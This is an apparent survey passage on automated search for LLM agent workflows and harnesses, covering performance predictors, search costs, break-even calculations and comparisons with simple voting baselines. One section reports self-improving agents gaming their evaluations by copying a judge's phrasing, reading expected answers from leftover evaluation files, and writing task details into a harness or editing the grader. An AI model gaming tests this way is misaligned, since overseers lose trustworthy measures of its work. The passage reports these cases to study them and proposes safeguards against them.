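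A signal this rough can be enough because AFlow's best designs score almost the same, so SCALE only had to avoid the bad ones. On the four benchmarks where Wang, Xu and colleagues report both figures, a workflow picked at random from AFlow's top five would score an average of 1.3 points below the winner. SCALE lost 1.0 point on the same benchmarks.

The loss may therefore be small more because these benchmarks are easy than because the predictor is accurate. An error of 16 points would probably cause a larger loss if one design were far better than the rest, or if progress depended on many small gains.

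### Predictors trained on earlier results

Another approach is to train a small model to predict a workflow's performance from the results of earlier workflows, as *GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances* (2025) proposed. The predictor treats a workflow as a graph, with model calls as points and the flow of text between them as connections. In *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows*, Trirat, Jeong and Hwang (2025) built a version that also reads the workflow's code and prompts, and predicts whether the workflow will solve a given task.

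The predictor was right for 80% of workflow and task pairs. But Trirat and colleagues had split the pairs at random, so the training data usually included each test pair's workflow on other tasks and its task with other workflows. When they trained the predictor on AFlow's workflows and tested it on those of another system, accuracy fell to 62%. In a separate comparison, three general language models prompted to make the predictions reached between 55% and 63%, while the trained predictor reached 85%. The prompted models' low accuracy is consistent with the weak self-predictions in SCALE.

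Trirat and colleagues then used predicted scores to guide workflow searches and tested the resulting workflows on seven benchmarks. The workflows averaged 62.6% when random scores guided the search, 74.4% with the predictor and 84.2% with real runs. Most of the gap between the predictor and real runs comes from HotpotQA, where workflows scored 13.4% with the predictor and 69.9% with real runs. Without HotpotQA, the averages are 84.6% with the predictor and 86.6% with real runs.

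The predictor, which was trained on MMLU, failed badly on HotpotQA but did well on DROP, although both benchmarks were new to it. Success on one unfamiliar task therefore doesn't guarantee success on another, and real runs are needed to check the predictions on each new task.

### Scoring an edit before it runs

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, predict the effect of edits to a coding agent's harness. At each step, a model proposes eight edits, a formula scores them, and the program runs only the one with the highest score. The formula is

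v = w₀r + w₁e₁ + … + w₈e₈ + b

where r is the parent agent's solve rate and e₁ to e₈ are eight numbers that represent the text of the edit. A standard text model turns the edit into 1,536 numbers, and a random projection compresses them to eight.

Before each search, the program sets the weights w and b by making 96 edits and testing each four times on 16 tasks. The search then takes 24 steps with the weights fixed. The table gives each method's average score on separate test tasks over twelve searches. HumanEval+ is a set of short programming problems.

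| Method | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, GPT-4o | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 81.2 | 82.3 | 22.0 | 57.4 |
| Best of the 96 calibration edits | 82.8 | 85.1 | 24.2 | 60.6 |
| Formula using only the parent's solve rate | 84.2 | 85.3 | 23.0 | 60.4 |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | 85.1 | 86.5 | 25.7 | 64.0 |
| Full formula | 87.0 | 86.6 | 28.4 | 65.2 |

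Every method used the same number of evaluations. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the full formula led Huxley-Gödel selection by 1.9 points, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.9 to 4.7) includes zero. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lead was 0.1 points. The comparison also used only the Huxley-Gödel method's rule for choosing parents, not its way of testing agents. Each new agent ran on a whole set of tasks, whereas the original method saves runs by testing agents one task at a time.

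There is better evidence that the text of an edit carries some information. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the full formula beat the version that used only the parent's solve rate by 2.8 points (interval 0.7 to 5.0). In the first step, when all eight edits had the same parent, the edit the formula chose scored 1.7 to 3.0 points higher than the first one proposed, depending on the model and benchmark.

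These gains came from a weak predictor, whose ranking of the edits had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.34 with their measured scores. If scores and predictions are normally distributed and their correlation is 0.25, choosing the highest-ranked of eight edits improves the score by about a third of a standard deviation over a random choice. Gains this small can add up over 24 steps.

The prediction did not save evaluations overall. Calibration used 7,296 of the 8,496 evaluations on HumanEval+, which left enough to test 24 new agents, compared with 176 under Huxley-Gödel selection. The formula would need far fewer evaluations per search if one calibration could serve many searches, but Darzi and colleagues fitted a new one each time and did not test whether it could be reused.

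### Generators trained in advance

Some methods need their data earlier, to train a language model that writes a workflow for each new question. MAS-GPT learns by imitation from a curated set of questions paired with workflows, and can then produce a workflow in one call. ScoreFlow instead learns from preferences, using a method that extends direct preference optimisation to take in the workflows' scores. Direct preference optimisation adjusts a model's weights to make the better of two outputs more likely.

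The trained generator can be used without labelled tasks, but they were needed earlier to find out which workflows were good. In Wang, Xu and colleagues' comparison, ScoreFlow used about 124 million tokens across six benchmarks, including the tokens used to produce training data and write workflows for the test questions. AFlow's searches used about 96 million. ScoreFlow averaged 89.8% on the test questions and AFlow 89.4%, so training a generator brought little benefit on these tasks.

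A generator may also work well only on questions similar to those it was trained on. When Ke and colleagues tested MAS-GPT on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, it averaged 28.9% with GPT-4o, against 27.1% for one chain-of-thought answer and 30.0% for self-consistency. With two other models, MAS-GPT scored slightly below chain-of-thought.

### When the signal rises and the work does not improve

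Any of these signals can reward something other than good work. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a test for one form of the problem. Write Ĵ for the measured score, J for real performance and hₜ for the design at step t. The search has over-optimised when

Ĵ(hₜ₊₁) > Ĵ(hₜ) and J(hₜ₊₁) < J(hₜ)

so that the score rises while performance falls. An exploit can also raise the score and leave performance unchanged, so the test does not catch every case. It also requires an independent measure of J, which a search without labels lacks.

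*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) explains that a larger search is more likely to select a candidate that an imperfect score overrates. Unlike a lucky score, this overrating may persist when the candidate is tested on new tasks. For example, if one answer is unusually common throughout a mathematics dataset, guessing it will raise the score on the test questions too.

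*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents built to find defects. In one case, an agent's reports came to match the judge's phrasing, and its score rose, but its precision in finding defects did not change. In other runs, the agents could access files left over from earlier evaluations, and some found the expected answers there. Across six sets of tests, these runs scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The researchers noticed because the agents had passed a test that was impossible to pass honestly, and including such a test on purpose is an easy safeguard.

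*Harmony Harness* (2026) gives a similar example from a search for a harness that writes secure code. The search accepted changes based on the raw search score and reached 100% on 30 tasks, compared with 46.7% for the original harness, but the perfect score was an artefact. A search can inflate its score by writing details of the search tasks into the harness or, if the harness can write to the grading files, by editing the grader. Locking those files protects the grader, and fresh tasks, preferably from a different source, can expose the copied details.

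Searches on coding benchmarks face the same risk. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say a key assumption of the Darwin Gödel Machine is that higher benchmark scores mean better coding.

Gaming does not always increase as agents improve. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested a line of self-improved agents on speeding up programs for graphics processors, a task not used in the search. Each agent could measure how fast its program ran in isolation. The researchers then used the programs in training three neural networks to see how much of the speedup remained. Later agents produced fewer speedups that disappeared in real use, even though the search had not measured this. The test covered only 38 combinations of program and setting and could not identify which changes to the agents were responsible.

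### Do safety checks stay valid after an agent revises itself?

A score can also go out of date. Methods that keep an archive rely on the score each design got when it was tested, but conditions may have changed since then. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied what this means for safety. They started with small, correct programs that decide whether an action is permitted, and had language models repeatedly revise them, mostly to make them more efficient.

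One revised program saved the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when the user's access token changed. It passed every test, but the researchers then changed the rules so that someone higher up could withdraw a permission without changing the token. The revised program kept acting on withdrawn permissions, while the original, which checked every request, remained correct. In one experiment, 22 of 24 programs revised by GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe after a change of this kind, although all had passed every earlier test.

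The next experiment used the archive and selection code of existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 searches, the old scores kept an unsafe program in use, even though each of those archives also contained a correct one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then continued the searches with and without rescoring the archive under the new rules:

| After 60 edits, out of 48 searches | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
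|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the updated tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the updated tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

A program counted as "fully correct" only if it also completed all permitted work, so refusing every request would not qualify. The independent tests combined events in new ways, and the three failures on them show that the reliability of even fresh scores depends on the quality of the tests.

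Detecting a failure does not stop it. Some searches keep the current program when every proposed replacement fails the tests, even if the current program has failed too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared this rule with one that returns to the original program, using the same failures and proposals for both. In all 14 cases where nothing passed, keeping the current program left an unsafe program running, while returning to the original restored safety. Returning to an old version is safe only if it passes the current tests, so the system must pause when no version does.

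Which program is edited next also matters. Starting from 42 failed programs, six generations of edits left 14 unsafe when they were made to the latest version, but only one when they were made to the original. The size of this difference depended on the model doing the editing.

Revision still helped under stricter checks. Whether programs were fully tested from the start or rolled back to the latest version that passed, the final versions were all correct and cost over 43% less to run than the originals. That figure excludes the cost of testing, so a program must run often enough for the savings to exceed that cost. The study covers small programs with explicit rules and assumes that the tests are right. Most agents have no complete written rules for what they are permitted to do.

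## What does a search cost, and when does it pay for itself?

A search costs money before its agent has done any useful work. Most of the money usually goes on running the candidate designs:

C = T · (n · k · c + m)

Here T is the number of iterations, n is the number of validation tasks, and k is the number of times each design attempts each task. One agent run costs c, and the meta agent's calls cost m per iteration. The formula leaves out the labour of collecting tasks with known answers.

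### What searches have cost

Hu and colleagues put the cost of one Meta Agent Search on ARC at about $500, mostly for running designs with GPT-3.5. Scoring its 25 designs on the validation questions took at least 2,500 runs, and more if any design needed repair, because the program restarts the evaluation after each repair. Running every design five times on the 60 test questions added 7,500 runs. If all runs cost the same, about three quarters of the $500 paid for test runs, which did not guide the search.

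A search on one of the other four benchmarks cost about $300. Three of these benchmarks had 128 validation questions and 800 test questions, so scoring 30 designs once on both sets takes 3,840 validation runs and 24,000 test runs. Judging by validation's share of the runs, the search itself may have cost little more than $40. Researchers need all the test scores to study how a search progresses, but someone who only wants a good agent can test only the winning design.

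Wang, Xu and colleagues measured 10⁶ to 10⁸ tokens for AFlow's searches. These would cost between $0.15 and $60 at GPT-4o mini's official price, which *AgentFactory* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Two reported costs fall within this range, although they involved other tasks and models. *EvoFlow* (2025) reports $1.22 for an AFlow search on competition mathematics with a Qwen model, and *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* reports about $44 for a search of 20 rounds.

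The Darwin Gödel Machine's search on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang, Hu and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350, or nearly $6 per task. At that rate, testing each of the search's roughly 41 working agents on 60 tasks would cost over $14,000. The rest of the money presumably went on longer tests for the best agents, the edits themselves and agents that didn't work. On Polyglot, which had shorter tasks and used a cheaper model, 60 tasks cost $5, so testing all 80 agents on 60 tasks would cost $400.

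The version of this search in which the starting agent did all the editing cost about $10,000 and reached 39.0%, compared with 50.0% for the full method. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stalls. On these figures, the first 19 points of improvement cost $10,000 and the next 11 cost another $12,000. Much of the difference in cost comes from testing fewer agents, since the cheaper version produced only about 26 working ones.

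### The break-even point

Suppose a search costs C and produces agent a, which solves a share pₐ of tasks at a running cost of cₐ per task. The old agent, b, solves a share p_b at a cost of c_b. After N tasks, the new agent has cost C + N·cₐ in total and solved N·pₐ tasks, so each correct answer has cost

(C + N·cₐ) / (N·pₐ)

With the old agent, each correct answer costs c_b/p_b. Setting the two equal and solving for N shows that the new agent gives cheaper correct answers after

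N = C / (pₐ·c_b/p_b − cₐ)

tasks. The first term in the bracket is what the old agent would cost to produce as many correct answers as the new one produces per task. If the bracket is zero or negative, the search never pays for itself, however many tasks follow. This happens whenever the running cost rises by at least the same proportion as the accuracy.

If a $300 search raises accuracy from 50% to 75% and both agents cost 2 cents per run, the old agent needs an average of 1.5 runs, or 3 cents, to produce as many correct answers as one run of the new agent. The new agent therefore saves 1 cent per task, and the search pays for itself after 30,000 tasks. If the new agent costs 3 cents per run, it saves nothing and the search never pays for itself.

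Many agents found by search use more model calls than the agents they replace. The winner on ARC solved 1.7 times as many puzzles as the vote over five answers, so it can cost at most 1.7 times as much to run without raising the cost per solved puzzle. If all calls cost the same, the limit is nine or ten calls per puzzle, depending on whether the vote needs an extra call to combine the answers. The winner makes 6 calls when none of its five candidate programs passes a worked example, 13 when one does and 41 when all five do. It could recover the cost of the search only if it often had no passing candidates.

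El and colleagues calculated the break-even point for their own repetitions of Meta Agent Search. Their design cost includes writing the agents and scoring them on the validation questions, but not the test runs. On DROP and MMLU, the search paid for itself after about 15,000 questions, but only when the meta agent was shown the seed agents alone. It did not pay for itself at any number of questions on the other two benchmarks or with the other two ways of using the archive.

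Greater accuracy did not guarantee that a search paid for itself. On MGSM, the agents from searches that saw only the seeds gave about 35% more correct answers than the best seed agent. These searches never broke even, so their agents must have cost at least about a third more per question. Searches with the full archive produced the most expensive agents to run, on average, and each new design cost more to write as the prompt grew.

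The figure of 15,000 is an average, and individual searches could differ from it widely. On DROP, the winning agents from three searches beat the best seed by an average of 7.8 points, and the standard deviation of their scores was also 7.8 points. A search whose winner scored one standard deviation below the average would therefore have found an agent no better than the seed, and would never have paid for itself.

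The best agent from the $22,000 Darwin search solved 2.5 times as many SWE-bench tasks as the starting agent. If both cost about $5.80 per task, the same formula gives a break-even point of roughly 2,500 tasks. But the best agent makes several attempts at each task. Three full attempts would raise its cost per task to more than 2.5 times the starting agent's, and the search would then never pay for itself.

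### What a correct answer is worth

An answer that costs 3 cents to produce may be worth many dollars to the person who needs it. The cost per correct answer is a good measure only if all correct answers are equally useful and users can easily recognise them. El and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis best suits domains with reliable ways to check an answer (strong verifiers). There, a user can run a cheap agent many times and keep the answers that pass. But a company with a thousand invoices needs each one processed correctly, and a second correct result for one invoice doesn't make up for a failure on another.

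Cost per correct answer can be a misleading measure, as the workflows in *EvoFlow* show. The search kept workflows with a wide range of running costs. The simplest solved 38.7% of questions at $0.00018 per question, and one of the best solved 72.6% at $0.0037. A correct answer therefore costs about 0.05 cents from the simplest workflow and 0.5 cents from the better one, so the simplest ranks higher on this measure even though it fails on most questions. Each additional correct answer from the better workflow costs about one cent, so that workflow is worth using when a correct answer is worth more than that.

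If v is how much more a correct answer is worth than a wrong one, the search pays for itself after

N = C / ((pₐ − p_b)·v − (cₐ − c_b))

tasks, provided the bracket is positive. In the earlier example, the agent that cost 3 cents per run never broke even. With v at $1 it breaks even after 1,250 tasks, and with v at $10 after about 120. If mistakes are expensive, v includes the loss they cause, which brings the break-even point closer still.

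El and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason not to run such a search just to save money on questions that are already cheap to answer. It is much less relevant to repairing software or auditing a payroll, where the running cost may be small compared with what is at stake. They also treat the hand-designed agents as free, which is reasonable for published designs. For a new kind of task, an engineer may have to write the agent, and the search could replace some of that work. In either case, the accuracy gain has to hold on new tasks, because a gain only on the validation set doesn't help the user.

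### Searches for cheaper agents

A search can also look for an agent that does the same work for less money. Yang, Zhao and colleagues adapted harnesses so that small models could replace a frontier model. On their seven business tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 89.7% at $1.74 per task with a general-purpose harness. Gemma 4 26B with an adapted harness averaged 80.2% at about 7 cents, which is 89% of the performance for 4% of the cost. On the budget approval task, the adapted harness gave the small model a step-by-step plan and fewer tools to choose from, and stopped it from sending the same message twice.

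They calculate that a $20 search pays for itself after 13 agent runs, on average across tasks and models. But they ran three searches for each combination of task and model and kept the best harness, so recovering the full $60 takes nearly 40 runs, which is still few for a routine business task.

Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on the cost of the additional failures. Switching from Gemini to Gemma saves an average of $1.66 per task and lowers accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points, so Gemini is still the better choice if a correct result is worth more than about $17.50. The results vary widely between tasks, however. On anomaly detection, Gemma was both cheaper and slightly more accurate, scoring 99.4% at 3 cents per task against Gemini's 98.9% at $1.45. On website management, Gemma scored only 45.6%, against Gemini's 76.7%.

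The payback also looks slower if the baseline is Gemma's original harness, which averaged 31.4% at about 4 cents per task. Measured by cost per correct answer, the three searches would take about 1,500 tasks to pay for themselves. But few businesses would use an agent that fails two thirds of the time, so the frontier model is usually the more relevant comparison.

The search in *AgentFactory* has targets for accuracy, cost and latency, and stops when a design meets all of them. On FinEval, a set of finance questions, the targets were 75% accuracy and a cost of $0.60. From iteration 13 the search found designs above the accuracy target, and by iteration 17 it had cut the cost from $1.14 to $0.60 while staying above that target. Across eight benchmarks, AgentFactory's agents averaged 83.9% with an inference cost of $0.68, compared with 78.5% and $2.13 for AFlow.

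This comparison is weak evidence about harness design, because the search could also fine-tune a small Llama model and use it for some of the work, while AFlow had only GPT-4o mini. When AFlow also used the Llama model, the costs were much closer, at $0.26 and $0.29. The inference costs also exclude fine-tuning, which could take up to four hours on four GPUs each time.

The SoL-Pi harness from Liu, Ye and colleagues saves tokens without changing the model. It lets the agent edit a file and run a test in a single request, and it replaces long tool outputs with short excerpts after two further requests. On the 51 EdgeBench tasks, it reduced the cost with GPT-5.6 Sol from $1,339 to $894, a saving of nearly $9 per task, while the average score fell from 44.8 to 42.0. Token use fell by 49%, but cost fell by only 33%. Providers charge less for text they have already processed and stored, and changing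 earlier text reduces how much they can reuse.

On Terminal-Bench 4, SoL-Pi solved 15 of 63 tasks for $211, and the original harness solved 18 for $286. SoL-Pi was therefore 12% cheaper per solved task. However, the original harness solved three more tasks for an extra $75, or about $25 each, which many users would pay for a finished programming task.

The search for SoL-Pi used more than 3,000 agent runs. If each run cost about as much as a SWE-bench task in the Darwin search, the total was about $17,500, and the EdgeBench savings would cover that after about 2,000 tasks. This is a rough guess because the tasks and models were different. Liu, Ye and colleagues hope that a cheaper harness will also make the next search cheaper, but they have not yet tested this.

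EnvOpt, which reorganises an agent's files and tools, also cuts running costs. The search by Li, Mao and colleagues on AutomationBench, a set of office tasks, cost $150 and took under seven hours. Among other changes, it turned emails into plain text and listed the commands for common operations, so the agent no longer had to look them up. The search developed the changes with Claude Haiku 4.5, but they also reduced costs for other models. Dividing the reported totals by the 200 test tasks gives these costs per task:

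| Model | Before | After | Tasks needed to recover $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.79 | $0.40 | about 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $1.18 | $0.38 | about 190 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.21 | $0.06 | about 970 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.09 | $0.01 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.024 | $0.008 | about 9,000 |

Accuracy rose for all five models despite the savings. The $150 covers the coding agent and the trial runs it started, but apparently not the validation after each step. One round of validation in the original environment would add about $20.

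### Sharing the cost between tasks

Most methods start a new search for every kind of task, but the lessons from one search may be useful for the next. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SWIFT, which has a model compare good and bad workflows from earlier searches and write down general rules for combining steps. SWIFT also derives formatting rules from workflows that partly succeeded but gave answers in a form the next step or the grader could not read. For a new task, a model is given these rules, a short task description and example workflows from other tasks, and it writes a complete workflow in a single call.

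This costs less than one cent per task type, because SWIFT doesn't test any candidates. With GPT-4o mini, its workflows averaged 85.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 82.3% for AFlow. Du and colleagues took AFlow's scores from another paper, so differences in the set-up may explain part of the gap. They kept all data from each target task out of the prompt. Without the formatting rules, the model added extra votes and recovery steps, which made the workflows more expensive to run and less accurate.

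The one cent excludes the cost of the earlier searches. If those cost $200 in total and their lessons are used for 100 new kinds of task, each kind's share is $2. A small C brings the break-even point closer, but there is no such point when a workflow's running cost rises faster than its accuracy, because each correct answer then costs more even if the search was free.

### What happens when models get cheaper

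Search prices soon become misleading. Hu and colleagues noted in their paper that GPT-4o mini was already better than the GPT-3.5 model they had used, at less than a third of the price. Tests by Li, Mao and colleagues show a larger, more recent drop. Without EnvOpt's changes, running AutomationBench with Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, cost about a ninth as much as with Haiku 4.5 from 2025, and the pass rate was 20.7% instead of 2.3%.

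If every price in the first break-even formula falls by the same factor, N stays the same. A search that needed 30,000 tasks to pay for itself still needs 30,000, but the user risks less money and has less to gain. But the search may not become cheaper as quickly as the agent. Yang, Zhao and colleagues found that a cheaper meta agent produced worse harnesses, so the user may still want an expensive model to write the designs.

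The user pays for the search upfront, but the savings come later and can shrink if the user switches to cheaper models. Suppose an agent handles the same number of tasks every month, its user keeps switching to cheaper models, and the saving per task shrinks tenfold a year. All future savings then add up to 1/ln 10 of a year's savings at today's rate, or a little over five months' worth. The search that needs 30,000 tasks to pay for itself at today's rate would therefore never do so unless the agent handled at least about 5,800 tasks a month. The EnvOpt table shows the same effect. The changes cut the cost of Claude Haiku 5.5 by about 69%, nearly as much as for Haiku 4.5, but the newer model was already so cheap that recovering the $150 takes nine times as many tasks.

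This calculation assumes that the agent works as well with each new model, which is not always true. Yang, Zhao and colleagues found that different small models needed different repairs, and they recommend a new search whenever the model changes. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues found that a workflow AFlow had developed with DeepSeek-V2.5 did notably worse on GPT-4o mini than one developed with GPT-4o mini. SoL-Pi transferred better. It still cut costs by a third, with a similar loss in score, when run with Opus 5, which had not been used in its search.

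Falling prices have the opposite effect when the user cares mainly about accuracy. The search gets cheaper while a correct answer stays just as valuable, so the search pays for itself sooner. But better models may leave less accuracy to gain. EnvOpt's changes raised Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate by 14.3 percentage points but Opus 5's by only 1.3, so almost all of the benefit for Opus 5 was the lower cost.

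## Do searched agents beat simpler uses of the same computing?

An agent found by search often makes many model calls per question, so beating a single call is weak evidence that its design is better. The same computing could go to several attempts at each question, longer reasoning by one agent, or one call to a larger model. A method that writes a new design for every question should also be compared with a small set of reusable designs. A search is worth running only if it beats the strongest of these alternatives.

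### What makes a comparison fair

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent systems, in which model calls with different roles read one another's output, as in most searched workflows. The multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these its lead disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine the results.

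PACE compares systems on six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and tool calls. It credits a system with an advantage only if that system beats another that used at least as much of the resources being compared. A single system that scored at least as well without using more rules out an advantage.

The number of agents understates what a discussion costs, because each agent also reads the others' messages. If K agents talk for T rounds, the run uses as many tokens as

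k = K·T + (T − 1)·K·(K − 1)·r

independent attempts, where r is the share of one attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and r at one half, k is 20. A vote over five answers is therefore a cheap rival for a five-agent debate.

A vote over several answers often scores higher than a more complex agent system. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed results from Choi and colleagues (2025) on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Single answers averaged 67.0%, a vote over five answers 74.7%, and a debate between five agents 71.5%. The vote used the answers that the agents gave before the debate began, so the debate used more computing and lowered the average score.

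A simple model shows how discussion or review can help a weak agent but hurt a strong one. Suppose each round corrects a fifth of the wrong answers and makes a tenth of the right ones wrong. Over repeated rounds, accuracy moves towards 67%, whatever the starting point. An agent that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, while an agent that starts at 80% falls to 76%.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares five multi-agent designs with a single agent that has the same budget of reasoning tokens, using questions that require facts from several documents. Across three model families, the single agent matched or beat the multi-agent designs, except when it could no longer make good use of the text in its context.

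### Automatic designs against a five-answer vote

Those two experiments used designs that people had written. Jwalapuram and colleagues instead tested six automatic methods, including Meta Agent Search, AFlow and MAS-ZERO, on science questions, hard mathematics, code repair and document search. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated that the automatic designs averaged 0.7 points below a single chain-of-thought answer and 4.1 points below a vote among five such answers.

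Some automatically designed agents cost ten times as much as the vote. That figure includes the search, so it would fall if people used the agents on many more questions, but the accuracy would stay the same. When Jwalapuram and colleagues analyzed the workflows, they found that some roles duplicated one another and that many workflows were essentially votes with additional steps.

The clear exception was the mathematics section of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where some automatic designs helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not consistently help GPT-4o. Switching to a larger model was a better use of tokens. GPT-5 with a vote over five answers beat the best workflows built on GPT-4o while using less than half as many tokens, although the two models' tokens differ in price.

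Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a task that suits division of labour, to check whether the choice of tasks explained the earlier results. The agent has to find several investors' trades in long tables of share prices, work out when each investor reached a profit target, and name the first or last to do so. The automatic designs still did worse than the vote. A hand-built workflow, which gives each model call only the prices for one investor and leaves the final comparison to ordinary code, beat them with every model except GPT-4o.

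So a good structure existed, but the searches missed it. However, the data set has only 16 validation problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 12.5 points. A search on so few problems could easily have discarded a better workflow.

### One agent playing every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests whether a workflow needs separate agents. A program keeps one conversation with one model and appends the next role's instructions at each step. Given the same text and settings, the same model is equally likely to give any particular reply whether the program treats it as one agent or several.

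The paper also introduces OneFlow, a variant of AFlow's search. One model proposes a workflow, a second trims it, and the search maximises α·P − β·C, where P is performance, C is cost, and α and β are their weights. Both searches ran for 20 rounds, and GPT-4o mini executed the workflows. The table shows the average score across six benchmarks and the total cost of running them.

| Method | Average score | Total cost |
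|---|---|---|
| One chain-of-thought answer | 75.3 | not reported |
| Vote over five answers | 73.1 | $4.92 |
| AFlow workflow, separate calls | 78.9 | $6.28 |
| AFlow workflow, one agent | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow workflow, separate calls | 79.0 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow workflow, one agent | 79.4 | $1.71 |

The searched workflows beat the best hand-made method by about four points. However, the vote over five answers was an unusually weak baseline, scoring 37.7% on MATH against 50.9% for a single answer. The model ran at temperature zero, which makes the five answers nearly identical, so a vote can correct little.

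The single agent followed a workflow that a search had found, so its success is not evidence against search, but it does suggest that separate agents are often unnecessary. Most of the saving came from OneFlow's shorter designs, which cut the cost from $6.28 to $2.14. Running them as one agent saved another $0.43.

This last saving comes from reusing stored computation. A language model turns each token it reads into numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to produce later tokens. It can keep them in memory, in a KV cache, to avoid processing the same text again. Suppose a task description has 1,000 tokens and three roles write 200 tokens each. If each role is a separate call that reads everything so far, the model processes 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 input tokens, or 3,600 in all. In one continuing conversation, it processes the task description once and then only the 400 tokens written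 by the first two roles, for a total of 1,400.

The dollar savings are estimates because the researchers could not control the cache for GPT-4o mini. They counted each token of the finished conversation once, as if reusing cached text were free, but providers charge a reduced rate for it. With the open model Qwen-3 8B, the researchers measured the time directly and found almost no saving. AFlow's workflow took 53.5 seconds per programming problem with one agent and 55.0 with separate calls, while OneFlow's took 4.8 seconds with one agent and 4.3 with separate calls.

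The single agent also receives the whole conversation, while a separate call might receive only part of it. This may be why switching to a single agent raised the score of AFlow's workflow on HumanEval from 86.8% to 90.5% with Qwen-3 8B. With GPT-4o mini on HotpotQA, the same switch lowered AFlow's score from 72.1 to 68.4.

All of this applies only to workflows built on one model. Keys and values depend on a model's weights, so a different model can't use them, and one model can't reproduce another's replies. In a small trial, workflows that AFlow designed to mix GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 79.5, compared with 80.4 for OneFlow's workflows using Haiku alone. One search can't show that mixing models is useless, particularly for workflows that send easy steps to a cheap model and hard steps to a strong one.

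### One design for every question, or a new one each time

AFlow uses one workflow for a whole benchmark (task level), while ScoreFlow writes a new one for each question (query level). Wang, Xu and colleagues compared them on four benchmarks. In the last two columns, a question counts as solved if any of the five answers was right.

| Benchmark | Best AFlow workflow | ScoreFlow | Five AFlow workflows together | Best AFlow workflow, run five times |
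|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 90.3 | 91.5 | 93.9 | 92.5 |
| HumanEval | 99.2 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| GSM8K | 96.6 | 97.8 | 97.4 | 96.9 |
| MATH | 82.9 | 84.4 | 87.0 | 83.4 |

Using a new workflow for every question scored less than one point higher on average than reusing a single workflow. This supports Wang, Xu and colleagues' conclusion that such query-level design is often unnecessary, at least on benchmarks as easy as these.

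They also argue that a few reusable workflows can cover as many questions as query-level design. That argument is weaker, because a question counts as covered if any workflow answers it correctly, and a system must still pick the right answer. On MATH, picking among the five workflows at random would score 79.8%, and perfect picking would score 87.0%. To equal ScoreFlow's 84.4%, a selection method would have to close about 63% of that gap without an answer key. On GSM8K, even perfect picking among the five scores below ScoreFlow.

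### Reliability and reach

The usual name for coverage over repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Researchers run each of N tasks n times, count the successes cᵢ on task i, and estimate

pass@k = (1/N) · Σᵢ [1 − C(n − cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n recorded ones are all failures. If a task succeeded once in four attempts, its pass@1 is 25% and its pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

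Which of two agents scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per task. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k, while an agent with a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt scores 20% with one attempt and 89% with ten.

Kim and colleagues used this measure to test whether harness optimisation makes an agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, or enables it to solve new ones. They ran Meta-Harness's search with small models, then compared each result with the original harness running either a larger model or the same model at higher reasoning effort.

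On LawBench, where the task is to predict criminal charges from a case description, the small model was GPT-OSS-20B and the large one GPT-OSS-120B.

| LawBench | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20B model, original harness | 18.9 | 53 |
| 20B model, optimised harness | 44.0 | 56 |
| 120B model, original harness | 28.0 | 60 |

The optimised small model led by 16 points with one attempt, fell behind at 11 attempts, and trailed by 4 points at 64. It still solved 49 of the 53 cases that it had solved at least once with its original harness, and it solved 7 new ones. The 49 retained cases account for 21 of the 25 points gained at a single attempt, so most of the improvement came from more reliably solving cases the model could already solve.

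That improvement is still useful to users. Nobody can run a test to find the right set of charges among 64 predictions, so the first column matters more in practice. Coverage matters when a program can check the answers, or when researchers want successful examples to train a model on.

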